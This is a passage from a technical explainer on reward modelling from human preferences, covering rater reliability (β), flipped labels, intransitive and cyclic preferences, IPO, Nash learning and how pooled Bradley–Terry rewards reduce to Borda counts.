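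If raters share the same rewards, their choices identify the ratios between their values of β without calibration data. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) uses this to estimate rewards and reliability together. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of the result, which holds under two conditions. Comparisons must link all the responses, directly or through other responses, and all the raters must be linked, directly or through other raters, by pairs that both raters judged and whose responses have unequal rewards. The choice probabilities then determine the rewards and the values of β, except for a constant added to all the rewards and a number, possibly negative, that multiplies the rewards and divides every β.

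Most preference datasets for language models record one choice per pair, so no two raters judge the same pair. A reward model still connects the raters indirectly, because it scores every response with the same parameters. Hosseini and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't cover this case.

### Calibrating each type of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues used calibration to estimate a separate β for each type of feedback. In their task, a robot moves across a grid of coloured squares, and the reward depends on the colours it crosses. A person first gave feedback according to a known reward function, and the researchers chose the β that made this feedback most likely. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

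In simulations with four known reward functions and five responses to each, this worked about as well as knowing the true β. When the simulated person was very noisy, it worked much better than assuming β = 1. The learner chose among 1,000 candidate reward functions, so unlike a reward model, it couldn't freely rescale the reward to compensate for a wrong β.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that *a* is better than *b* by 2 and that *b* is better than *a* by 2, and the person picks the worse option by mistake. If the learner assumes β = 0.5, the probability it assigns to the wrong hypothesis rises from 50% to 73%. It rises to 88% with β = 1 and to 99.97% with β = 4.

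Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when estimating β, and their simulations are the better support for this advice. They also argue that underestimating β is safe when the person never errs, because the true reward then has the highest likelihood whatever β the learner assumes. That claim is too strong in general, because a reward function that ranks the options the same way but with wider gaps between them would make the same choices even more likely.

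The researchers then simulated demonstrators with systematic biases, which no value of β describes exactly. Fitting β still helped with demonstrators who neglected the future or fixated on the most intense moment, though often much less than knowing the bias would have. It did not help with demonstrators who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Their best-fitting β varied across reward functions, so a value calibrated on one did not carry over to another.

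The value of β also affects which type of feedback a robot should ask for. Demonstrations were the most informative feedback from a highly rational person, but comparisons were more informative from a careless one, even when β was the same for both types of feedback. A careless demonstrator may choose any of a huge number of uninformative trajectories, whereas the robot can pick two trajectories that will be useful to compare. The common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons is therefore not always best.

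In a user study, seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The researchers had made demonstrations hard by making the controls slippery. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations, and helped especially when the learner could choose between the two types of feedback. It made little difference for comparisons alone, because participants answered them almost perfectly. The study is small, and comparing paths on a grid is probably much easier than comparing two long answers.

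It is also unclear how to calibrate raters of text. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs people to adopt a reward that someone else gives them. A developer could ask raters to pick the shorter of two responses and then count the raters' mistakes, but a rater who makes none may still miss an error in a proof.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the rewards and a β for every rater from the comparisons alone. Their method alternates between the two. With the rewards held fixed, it gives a higher β to raters who more often pick the higher-scoring item. A rater who did so in 7 out of 10 pairs with a reward gap of 1 would get a β of ln(7/3), or about 0.85, and one who did so in 5 would get 0. With each β held fixed, the method refits the rewards so that raters with a β near 0 have little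 influence. After each round, it rescales the rewards to a standard spread to keep the scale fixed.

Shejole and colleagues tested the method on two datasets with known right answers. In one, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgements of which of two people in photographs was older. In the other, 624 workers made about 12,000 judgements of which of two passages was harder to read. The table gives the share of pairs that each method put in the right order:

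| Method | What varies between raters | Face ages | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | Nothing | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | Probability of reversing an answer | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Shejole and colleagues | β | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and co-authors introduced in 2013, assumes that a rater reports the Bradley–Terry choice with probability q and otherwise reports the opposite. Estimating raters' reliability improved results by at most two percentage points on reading difficulty and 0.2 points on face ages. The gain on faces may be small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions with large age differences.

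Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the face data until 44% of the workers were spammers. Plain Bradley–Terry then lost substantial accuracy, while methods that estimated each rater's reliability lost much less. These methods therefore seem most useful when a developer can't screen raters first.

In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) claim to give the first proof that, when raters differ in reliability, estimating their reliability gives strictly more precise scores than assuming all raters are equally reliable. The proof applies to large samples and assumes that the raters' choices follow the model.

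When two responses are nearly equal, the information in a choice is proportional to β², so one answer from our careful rater carries as much information as 64 from our careless one. If we know both values of β, giving both raters' answers equal weight takes about 1.6 times as many comparisons to reach the same precision as weighting them correctly. Discarding the careless rater's answers would lose only about 1.5% of the information.

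With real raters, we have to estimate β, which takes data. In simulations without malicious raters, Shejole and colleagues found that methods with a β for each rater lost some accuracy when comparisons were scarce. Predicting β from what is known about raters can reduce the data needed. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) model β as a weighted sum of characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with language models, and use one reward function for all raters. They fix the scale by setting one characteristic's weight to 1.

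They fitted this model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM. The estimated β was 0.28 higher for participants aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group, and 0.20 higher for those somewhat familiar with language models. Fluency in English added only 0.01. The confidence intervals are very narrow, but the calculation treats the comparisons as independent even though they come from about 1,500 people.

Liu, Lu and Sun also used the model to choose the best of several responses. They compared picking the response with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward with picking the one with the highest estimated reward. The first rule did better in 17 of 20 settings, as judged by another reward model. Both rules used the same estimates of β, so the result shows a benefit from accounting for uncertainty but doesn't show whether letting reliability vary helps.

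β can also vary with the question. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work in which it depends on both the rater and the query, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies it between comparisons according to how reliable each is expected to be.

### Random answers and flipped labels

Even with a low β, mistakes become rare on obvious pairs, but raters who click the wrong button or stop reading make mistakes there too. Crowd-BT can represent this. If d is the reward gap, its probability of choosing the better response is

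q σ(d) + (1 − q) σ(−d) = (2q − 1) σ(d) + (1 − q).

With q = 0.95, this becomes 0.9 σ(d) + 0.05, the likelihood Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 for raters who answer at random 10% of the time. We therefore can't tell from choices alone whether a rater answers 10% of questions at random or reverses 5% of their answers. Crowd-BT estimates a separate q for each rater.

Low β and reversed answers are hard to tell apart on close pairs. A rater with q = 0.9 and a rater with β = 0.78 both choose the better response 68% of the time at a gap of 1. At a gap of 8, the rater with q = 0.9 chooses it 90% of the time and the rater with β = 0.78 chooses it 99.8% of the time. A developer could therefore check which model fits by giving raters some very easy pairs. The results on faces and passages don't show which model is better, since each did better once and the differences were small.

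If a developer knows the rate of reversed answers, correcting for it is simple. When raters reverse a share η of their answers at random and we observe a winning p of the time, the share without reversals would be

(p − η) / (1 − 2η).

With p = 0.8 and η = 0.1, the corrected share is 0.875, and the fitted gap rises from 1.39 to 1.95. If raters in fact reversed no answers, this correction would exaggerate the gap.

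Hosseini and colleagues describe two methods that apply such corrections to language models. Robust DPO, from 2024, assumes labels are flipped at random and changes the loss of Direct Preference Optimization to compensate. RE-PO, from 2026, estimates how reliable each rater is and how likely each label is to be correct, then gives doubtful labels less weight.

### Raters who are reliably wrong

A rater with a negative β usually prefers the worse response. With β = −1 and a reward gap of 1, the rater picks the better response only 27% of the time. If we know to reverse these answers, they are right 73% of the time and as informative as those of a rater with β = 1.

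It is hard to know which raters' choices to reverse, because changing the sign of every reward and every β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. If three raters agree with one another and a fourth consistently disagrees with them, the model fits the comparisons equally well whether it treats the fourth rater as reliably wrong or the other three.

Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by siding with the majority. Their method starts with all rewards equal and all raters equally trusted, so the first update follows the larger group. Raters who agree with the estimated reward then gain influence, and the β of those who consistently oppose it becomes negative. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one reliably wrong one, the method always found the right direction, but it never did with one reliable rater and three wrong ones. When runs started from large random rewards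 instead, it found the right direction only 36% of the time, even with a reliable majority.

With ten raters, the method succeeded in about 99% of runs whenever reliable raters outnumbered reliably wrong ones, mostly regardless of how many answered at random. Reversing a rater's answers helps only if the rater is consistently wrong. When the fourth rater reversed answers only a quarter or half the time, the method gave that rater a β near zero or slightly positive.

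The researchers also trained simulated robots with four simulated raters, one of whom was reliably wrong. When the task was to sweep an object into a hole, their method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. A standard method that weighted all raters equally stayed near zero, and a method that filters out suspicious comparisons succeeded about half as often as theirs. The differences were smaller when the unreliable rater answered at random instead.

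In another task with five raters, two reliable and two random, the robot scored 533 after 500 comparisons when the fifth rater was reliably wrong and 263 when the fifth also answered at random. The gap had closed by 3,000 comparisons. On the same task, a version of the learner that estimated a probability of reversal instead of a signed β learned more slowly and finished with a lower score.

These experiments tested the method under favourable conditions. The simulated raters followed the formula the learner assumed, and in the robot tasks each had a β of exactly 1, 0 or −1. The experiments don't show how common reliably wrong raters are among people who compare text.

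### Noise or a different reward

All these repairs assume that raters share one reward and differ only in how noisily they follow it, or in whether they favor higher or lower reward. Xie and colleagues explicitly attribute disagreement among couriers judging the difficulty of delivery routes to differences in expertise, not preferences. The assumption of a shared reward is reasonable for delivery routes, and more so for the ages of people in photographs, where there is a right answer. It is much less safe when raters judge which reply is more helpful.

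If raters want different things, a model of reliability can do more harm than treating everyone equally. Suppose 70 raters prefer short answers with log odds of 2, and 30 prefer long answers equally strongly. Plain Bradley–Terry would combine them into a gap of 0.63 in favour of short answers. A model with signed β can fit every choice probability exactly by giving the 70 a β of 1 and the 30 a β of −1. It would then learn a gap of 2, as if everyone preferred short answers, and count those 30 raters' votes for long answers as evidence for short ones.

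The PRISM estimates have a similar ambiguity. Older participants may have judged more carefully, or the single fitted reward may match their preferences better than those of younger participants.

The assumption that two raters differ only in β can be tested when they judge the same pairs. If it holds, one rater's log odds are the same multiple of the other's on every pair. Suppose a careful rater has log odds of 2 on one pair and 1 on another. A rater with an eighth of that β should have log odds of 0.25 and 0.125. If the second rater's log odds were 0.25 and −0.5, a difference in β alone could not explain them.

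Most preference datasets lack the repeated judgements that this test needs. The test also can't distinguish a rater who is reliably wrong from one who wants exactly the opposite of what the other raters want, because both have log odds that are a constant negative multiple of theirs.

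## Whether one score per response can represent preferences

Raters with different values of β can still share a single score for every response. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that such scores exist and that the logistic function converts the gap between two scores into a choice probability. Either assumption can fail without the other. When we pooled a careful and a careless rater, the choice probability still rose with the reward gap but did not follow the logistic curve. In other cases, no set of scores fits the choices, so changing the curve doesn't help.

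### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Real choices are noisy, so psychologists restate the condition in terms of probabilities. Suppose raters choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time.

- **Weak stochastic transitivity** requires them to choose A over C at least half the time.
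- **Strong stochastic transitivity** requires them to choose A over C at least as often as they make the more lopsided of the other two choices.

If the weak condition holds for every set of three responses, we can rank the responses by giving each one a score, so that the higher-scoring response in any pair wins most of its comparisons with the other, and equal scores mean a tie. If the condition fails for even one set of three, no such scores exist.

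The strong condition holds whenever the choice probability rises with the score gap, whatever the shape of the curve. The gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps, so it is at least as large as either. A particular curve demands more. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time:

| Assumption | How often A must beat C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
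| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 80% |
| Bradley–Terry (the product rule for odds) | 90.3% |
| Thurstone, Gaussian noise | 91.4% |

The earlier typo example falls between the first two rows. Suppose raters prefer a clean answer to the same answer with a typo 95% of the time. They also slightly prefer a quite different answer to both, choosing it 51% of the time over the clean version and 53% of the time over the one with the typo. These majorities give a ranking, with the different answer first and the one with the typo last. But strong stochastic transitivity would require raters to choose the different answer over the one with the typo at least 95% of the time. No increasing function of a score gap can fit these choices, so replacing the logistic curve with another increasing curve would not help.

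### A cycle

A single rater can violate even the weak condition. Suppose a rater likes short answers and overlooks small differences in accuracy. Answer B is slightly longer and more accurate than A, and C is slightly longer and more accurate than B. The rater prefers A to B and B to C because the first answer in each pair is shorter, but prefers C to A because the difference in accuracy is too large to overlook. Disagreement between raters can produce the same cycle.

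Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. The log odds of each preference are ln 4, or about 1.39, and the three add up to 4.16. Under Bradley–Terry, each log odds equals the gap between two scores, and the gaps around a loop always add up to zero because each score is added once and subtracted once. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the sum of the log odds around a loop to measure how far a set of preferences is from fitting any reward.

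If raters compare the three pairs equally often, maximum likelihood gives all three responses the same score and predicts that each response in a pair is preferred half the time. The average loss is 0.69 per comparison, whereas a model that used the true probabilities would reach 0.50. More data does not close this gap.

Now suppose raters compare A with B 1,000 times and each of the other pairs 100 times. Their preferences have not changed, but the best fit now puts A above C by 0.57 and C above B by 0.57. The 1,000 comparisons of A with B have the most weight in the fit, and C falls halfway between A and B because it wins half of its comparisons overall. The resulting order (A, C, B) contradicts two of the three majorities, while the order (A, B, C) would contradict only one. If raters had compared B with C most often, the order would have been (B, A, C).

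Training would then amplify this effect of uneven sampling. With λ = 0.1 and a starting model that generates each response equally often, the trained policy generates A about 290 times as often as C, even though raters prefer C to A 80% of the time. Developers can easily end up with uneven samples when they draw pairs from a policy, because the responses it generates most often are also compared with each other most often.

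Dong and colleagues point out that the reward model's internal features affect whether a cycle is visible. They split the avoidable part of the loss into two terms. The first comes from distinctions between responses that the features miss, and the second from how badly a single score fits the distinctions that remain. Richer features reduce the first term but can increase the second. On our cycle with equal sampling, a model with no useful features has an avoidable loss of 0.19, all from the first term. A model that distinguishes all three responses has the same avoidable loss, all from the second.

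### When one response always wins

Even when responses can be ranked, their scores may be undetermined. As we saw, if one response wins every recorded comparison, the fitted gap between the two scores has no upper limit. When the win rate is close to 100%, small changes in it also imply large changes in the gap. A win rate of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6, 99.9% to 6.9, and 99.99% to 9.2.

Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) because a policy trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) may end up always writing the same response. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they argued that a separately trained reward model regularises the final policy, limiting how closely it can fit the data. DPO loses this regularisation because it removes the reward model.

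The derivation starts with a more general objective. The policy generates a response y, a fixed policy μ generates a competing response y′, and p is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. Training maximises the average of Ψ(p), where Ψ is any non-decreasing function, minus the usual KL penalty with weight λ.

If Ψ(p) is the log odds and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, then Ψ(p) is r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over the alternatives y′ gives r(y) minus a constant, which yields the ordinary RLHF objective. But the log odds go to infinity as p approaches 1. IPO uses Ψ(p) = p instead, so a response's reward is its average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so training can multiply the odds between two responses by at most exp(1/λ).

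The corresponding loss for one comparison is

(λ log [π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − λ log [π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)] − ½)²,

where y₁ is the chosen response. (The version given earlier, with a target of 1 instead of ½, is the same loss with a different scale for λ.) If raters choose y₁ 73% of the time, the best-fitting gap is 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23. With λ = 0.1, this multiplies the policy's odds by 10, compared with about 21,000 under DPO. If y₁ always wins, IPO multiplies the odds by 148, and DPO has no limit. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO avoided it.

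A drawback of IPO's fixed target, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes, is that it strengthens the training signal on pairs with a small true gap and weakens it on pairs with a large one. If each pair has one label, a pair that differs by a missing comma and a pair that differs by a dangerous medical error both get a target of ½. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the IPO loss, like the DPO loss, controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both probabilities can drift far from their original values together.

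IPO does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, but it still ranks responses by a single number, which depends on μ. Suppose μ produces A and B each ten times as often as C, giving our cycle the same imbalance as before. The average chances of winning are then 63% for A, 50% for C and 37% for B, the same misleading order. The effect is milder because the reward is bounded. With λ = 0.1, the policy produces A 3.6 times as often as C, compared with 290 times under Bradley–Terry.

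### Tests on people

In 1969 Amos Tversky tested whether individuals' preferences form cycles by offering students gambles in which a slightly larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. Some students chose the larger prize when two gambles were similar and the better chance when they were very different, like the rater who overlooks small differences in accuracy.

It is hard to tell whether such people have cyclic preferences. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the results were consistent with transitive preferences that change from one occasion to the next. Suppose a person ranks three responses A, B, C on a third of occasions, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Their preferences are transitive on every occasion, but they prefer A to B, B to C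 and C to A two thirds of the time each. Cyclic preferences could produce the same choices, and a single fixed score per response can't represent them under either explanation.

Dong and colleagues fitted reward models to human data that included joke ratings and sushi rankings. As they gave the model richer features, a single score became a worse fit for the distinctions those features revealed, and the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. These results do not show that any individual's preferences are intransitive, because the researchers derived the joke and sushi pairs from each person's own ratings or ranking, which can't contain a cycle. Any cycles in the pooled data must therefore come from disagreement between people. Their measure of misfit also rises when preferences are transitive but follow a curve other than the logistic.

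To test whether one score per response can represent an individual rater's preferences, a researcher would need that rater to judge the same pairs of chatbot responses many times. Distinguishing a 60% preference from a coin toss at two standard errors takes about 100 independent judgements per pair, or 300 for the three pairs in a possible cycle. The judgements would not be independent if the rater remembered earlier answers. Standard RLHF data can't replace this experiment, because most pairs have only one label and data collected as rankings can't contain cycles.

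### Tests on language models

Transitivity is much easier to test in language models, because researchers can repeat a question as often as they like. In 2025 Yi Xu and co-authors reported that language models acting as judges made intransitive choices, so the ranking of the systems they judged depended on which baseline each system was compared with.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models with publicly available weights. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

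One study measured how far the choices among each set of three items fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. Some shortfall would appear by chance even if one score per item determined the choice probabilities, so the study also simulated choices from a model without cycles for comparison. In that model, the choice probability could be any non-decreasing function of the difference between two items' average win rates, which avoided assuming a logistic curve. That difference only approximates a score gap, so a shortfall slightly larger than the simulated one may not mean much.

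The observed shortfall was larger than the simulated one in nearly every case, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. The excess averaged 9 percentage points per set of three for OLMo 3 7B on the pedestrian dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

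Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers mix several consistent rankings. They fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores, and in most cases it predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. But the mixture doesn't explain all the violations. On the pedestrian dilemmas, the fitted mixture had just one ranking for Gemma 4 31B, yet that model's excess shortfall was still about 3 points. They acknowledge that they can't separate a mixture from correlated noise, which also breaks strong stochastic transitivity in the typo example.

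These experiments measured the models' own preferences, not their judgements of chatbot responses. They matter for reward modelling because AI systems now supply many of the labels, and a developer who uses an AI system as a rater can't assume its choices follow a single score. The direct evidence against a single score is stronger for language models than for individual human raters, who are much harder to test.

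### Modelling pairs instead of scores

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. This model can represent our cycle exactly, by predicting 80% for each pair.

Without scores there is no reward to maximise, so the researchers treat training as a game in which two policies each try to write the response that raters prefer. At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can win more often by changing its behaviour. In the 80% cycle, a policy that always wrote A would lose to C 80% of the time. A policy that writes each response a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent, so this mixture is the equilibrium.

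If one response beats every other response more than half the time, the equilibrium policy always writes it. Adding a KL penalty for both players keeps them near the starting model and also makes the equilibrium unique. The equilibrium policy π(y | x) is then proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp(P(y beats π)/λ),

where P(y beats π) is the average chance that y beats the policy's own responses. IPO's optimal policy has the same form, except that a fixed μ supplies the opponents. This connection also holds in training, since an online version of IPO is equivalent to one of Munos's algorithms, according to the 2024 survey of preference tuning.

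The equilibrium policy can favor a response other than the one with the highest average win rate. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. A has the highest average win rate, at 65%, but without a KL penalty the equilibrium policy produces C two thirds of the time and A and B a sixth of the time each. A policy that often produced A would lose to C, and one that often produced B would lose badly to A. The equilibrium policy maximizes its win rate against the strongest possible opponent rather than against typical responses.

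A preference model also takes more computation to use. Scoring 16 responses to a prompt takes 16 evaluations with a reward model, but comparing every pair with a preference model takes 120. Finding the equilibrium is also difficult, because each policy's best response changes as the other learns. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stabilises training by keeping the policy close to both the starting model and a moving average of its earlier versions. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which generate images.

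The general preference model that Yifan Zhang and co-authors proposed in 2025 gives each response several numbers instead of one, which lets it represent cycles without evaluating every pair. Suppose A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on a circle, and the log odds of one response beating another are 1.6 times the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 80% of the time, though the model has evaluated each response only once.

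*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability distribution over ratings. It models a comparison as drawing a rating for each response from its distribution and preferring the response with the higher rating. The method is meant to measure uncertainty and absolute quality, but it can also represent some cycles. If A's rating is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's is equally likely to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's is equally likely to be 3, 5 or 7, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. With three independent distributions, the three win rates can't all exceed about 62%, so this method could not reproduce our 80% cycle.

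### Whether the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that reward models only need to rank responses correctly. If the learned reward is an increasing function of the true one, the best response still has the highest score, even if the logistic curve is wrong. They call this property order consistency and argue that the Bradley–Terry model has it and that an ordinary binary classifier can have it too. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups with six language models.

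The argument works well when a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, because only the order of the scores affects which one is kept. It is weaker for training with a KL penalty, where the gaps between scores also matter. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, but the reward model learns 2, 0.1 and 0, which preserves the order but not the gaps. With a KL coefficient of λ = 0.5 and a starting model that produces all three equally often, training on the true rewards gives probabilities of 54%, 45% and 1%. Training on the learned rewards gives 96%, 2% and 2%, so the policy rarely produces the second response, though it is nearly as good as the first.

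Whether the fitted order is right depends on which kind of transitivity holds. Under strong stochastic transitivity, if A beats B, then A does at least as well as B against every other response. So if raters compare all pairs equally often, A wins at least as many comparisons in total as B. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by their total wins, so the order is right even if the model's logistic curve is wrong.

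Weak stochastic transitivity does not guarantee that the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses in the order that majorities prefer. In the typo example, with 100 comparisons per pair, the clean answer wins 144, the different answer wins 104 and the one with the typo wins 52. A majority prefers the different answer to each of the others, but the model ranks the clean answer first because it beats the copy with the typo so often.

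Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. If several raters judge each pair, the developer can replace their answers with the majority vote before fitting the reward. The fitted reward then ranks responses by how many others they defeat, which social choice theorists call the Copeland rule. In the typo example, the different answer defeats two others and the clean answer defeats one, so the reward ranks them correctly.

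Xiao and colleagues argue that this also helps explain why RLHF works in practice, since most pairs have only one label and so have a unanimous "vote". But a single label is a noisy estimate of what most people prefer. If one rater judged each pair in the typo example, the different answer would win both its comparisons only 27% of the time. Majority votes also recreate the problem that motivated IPO. After the vote, a 51% preference is treated as certain, and the winner's score can rise without limit unless something else restrains it.

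In a cycle, there is no right order for a reward model to preserve. The methods give these results:

| Method | 80% cycle, equal sampling | 80% cycle, A and B compared ten times as often | Cycle with win rates of 90%, 60% and 60%, equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Tie | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| IPO | Tie | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| Majority vote, then Bradley–Terry | Tie | Tie | Tie |
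| Nash equilibrium without a KL penalty | A third each | A third each | C two thirds, A and B a sixth each |

A classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison would have the same sampling problem. In the second cycle, A wins 75% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 25%, so the classifier would learn the same order as Bradley–Terry. Majority votes and Nash learning remove the effect of sampling if the data are good enough to estimate each pair's majority or probability. They still give different results for the last cycle. Majority votes produce a tie, which leaves the policy at the starting model's proportions, while the Nash equilibrium favours C. More comparisons would not remove this difference, because both methods already have the correct preferences for every pair.

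## Pooling raters who want different things

If 60% of raters choose one response over another, each rater may be unsure and lean slightly toward it, or 60% may firmly want that response and 40% the other. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns the same reward gap of 0.41 in both cases. In the second case, that gap matches no rater's preference and doesn't measure how much either group cares.

### How often raters disagree, and why

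InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a separate group who supplied no training data agreed 77% of the time. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) reports that researchers and raters agreed less often on Anthropic's chatbot data, about 63% of the time.

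The researchers disagreed even though they knew the task well, which suggests that carelessness isn't the only cause of disagreement. But agreement also depends on how similar the responses are, so a lower agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean worse raters.

Two raters would agree 73% of the time if each had an 84% chance of choosing the better response, as we calculated earlier. They would also agree 73% of the time if nobody made mistakes but 84% of raters wanted one response and 16% wanted the other. We could tell the two cases apart by asking the same raters again. They would repeat their earlier answers 73% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

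If the raters gave the same answer when asked again 85% of the time, then 15 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement would come from inconsistency and 12 from stable differences between raters. This assumes that raters don't remember their earlier answers. Stable differences can come from misread instructions as well as from different values, since a rater may misread the instructions the same way twice.

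In 2024 Michael Zhang and co-authors sorted the disagreements in two preference datasets by cause. They attributed most of them to things like ambiguous prompts and different tastes in style, and a minority to labelling errors. This is evidence against treating all disagreement as noise, although a difference in stylistic taste is not a disagreement about moral values.

### What a pooled score measures

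Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. It can be the rater's income, the day of the week, or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful response or the less harmful one. Random errors count too, since we can treat them as an unobserved influence.

Their main theorem shows that a Bradley–Terry reward model that ignores hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, provided the developer samples pairs uniformly, has unlimited data and can give each response any score. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the responses in the set, with a comparison against itself counted as one half.

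The proof takes a few lines. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which means that each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a over c), summing over every other response c.

Adding one half to both sides, for the comparison of a with itself, makes the right side n times the Borda count of a, where n is the number of responses. The left side becomes S(r(a)), where S(x) is the sum of σ(x − r(c)) over all n responses c. S is the same function for every response and rises with x, so a response with a higher Borda count has a higher score. The result still holds if the developer adds a penalty on large scores.

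The proof doesn't depend on why raters choose as they do. If they make no mistakes, a response's Borda count is its average percentile in the raters' own rankings, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove. A rater's first choice therefore counts the same whether the rater desperately needs it or only mildly prefers it.

### The financial-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a company that trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers, most of whom have high incomes, which responses they find more helpful. Most customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

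Suppose that 80% of users value the other content at 1 and the aid information at 0.9, while the remaining 20% value them at 0 and 10. The aid information has the higher average reward, at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.72 compared with 0.80. But if raters make no mistakes, they choose the other content in 80% of comparisons. The reward model then scores it ln 4, or about 1.39, above the aid information, and training with λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of writing the other content rather than the aid information by about a million.

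If each rater is instead Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the high-income users choose the other content with probability σ(0.1), or 52.5%, and the low-income users almost never do. The other content wins 0.8 × 0.525 = 42% of comparisons, so the reward model now ranks the aid information first.

| β of every rater | Other content wins | Fitted gap in favour of aid information, divided by β |
|---|---|---|
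| 0.1 | 46% | 1.77 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 58% | −0.03 |
| No mistakes | 80% | Other content ranks first |

The true average gap is 1.92, so the noisiest raters give the best estimate of it. A rater who barely cares splits their choices almost evenly, so those choices nearly cancel out, while a rater who cares a lot chooses the same way nearly every time. Noise therefore gives strong preferences more influence on the total, for the same reason that we could infer the size of the gaps between routes from the driver's mistakes in the earlier example. With the raters here, the order flips at a β of about 5.

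This works well only if the noise is large compared with the gaps. If the low-income users valued the aid information at 3 instead of 10, the average gap would fall from 1.92 to 0.52, but with β = 1 the other content's share of wins would rise only from 42% to 43%. Noisier raters also require more data. At β = 0.1, distinguishing the 46% share from an even split at two standard errors takes about 500 comparisons.

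A rater can also choose consistently without having a strong preference. A low-income student who always chooses the aid information might need it badly (a large reward gap) or might read carefully (a high β). Methods that estimate a β for each rater assume everyone has the same reward, while the calculation above assumes everyone has the same β. We can't tell from anonymous choices which assumption is right.

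Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled fit still ranks responses by average reward if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response, under a mild condition on the shape of that noise. The noise isn't the same for every response in the financial-aid example, because raters' opinions vary much more about the aid information than about the other content.

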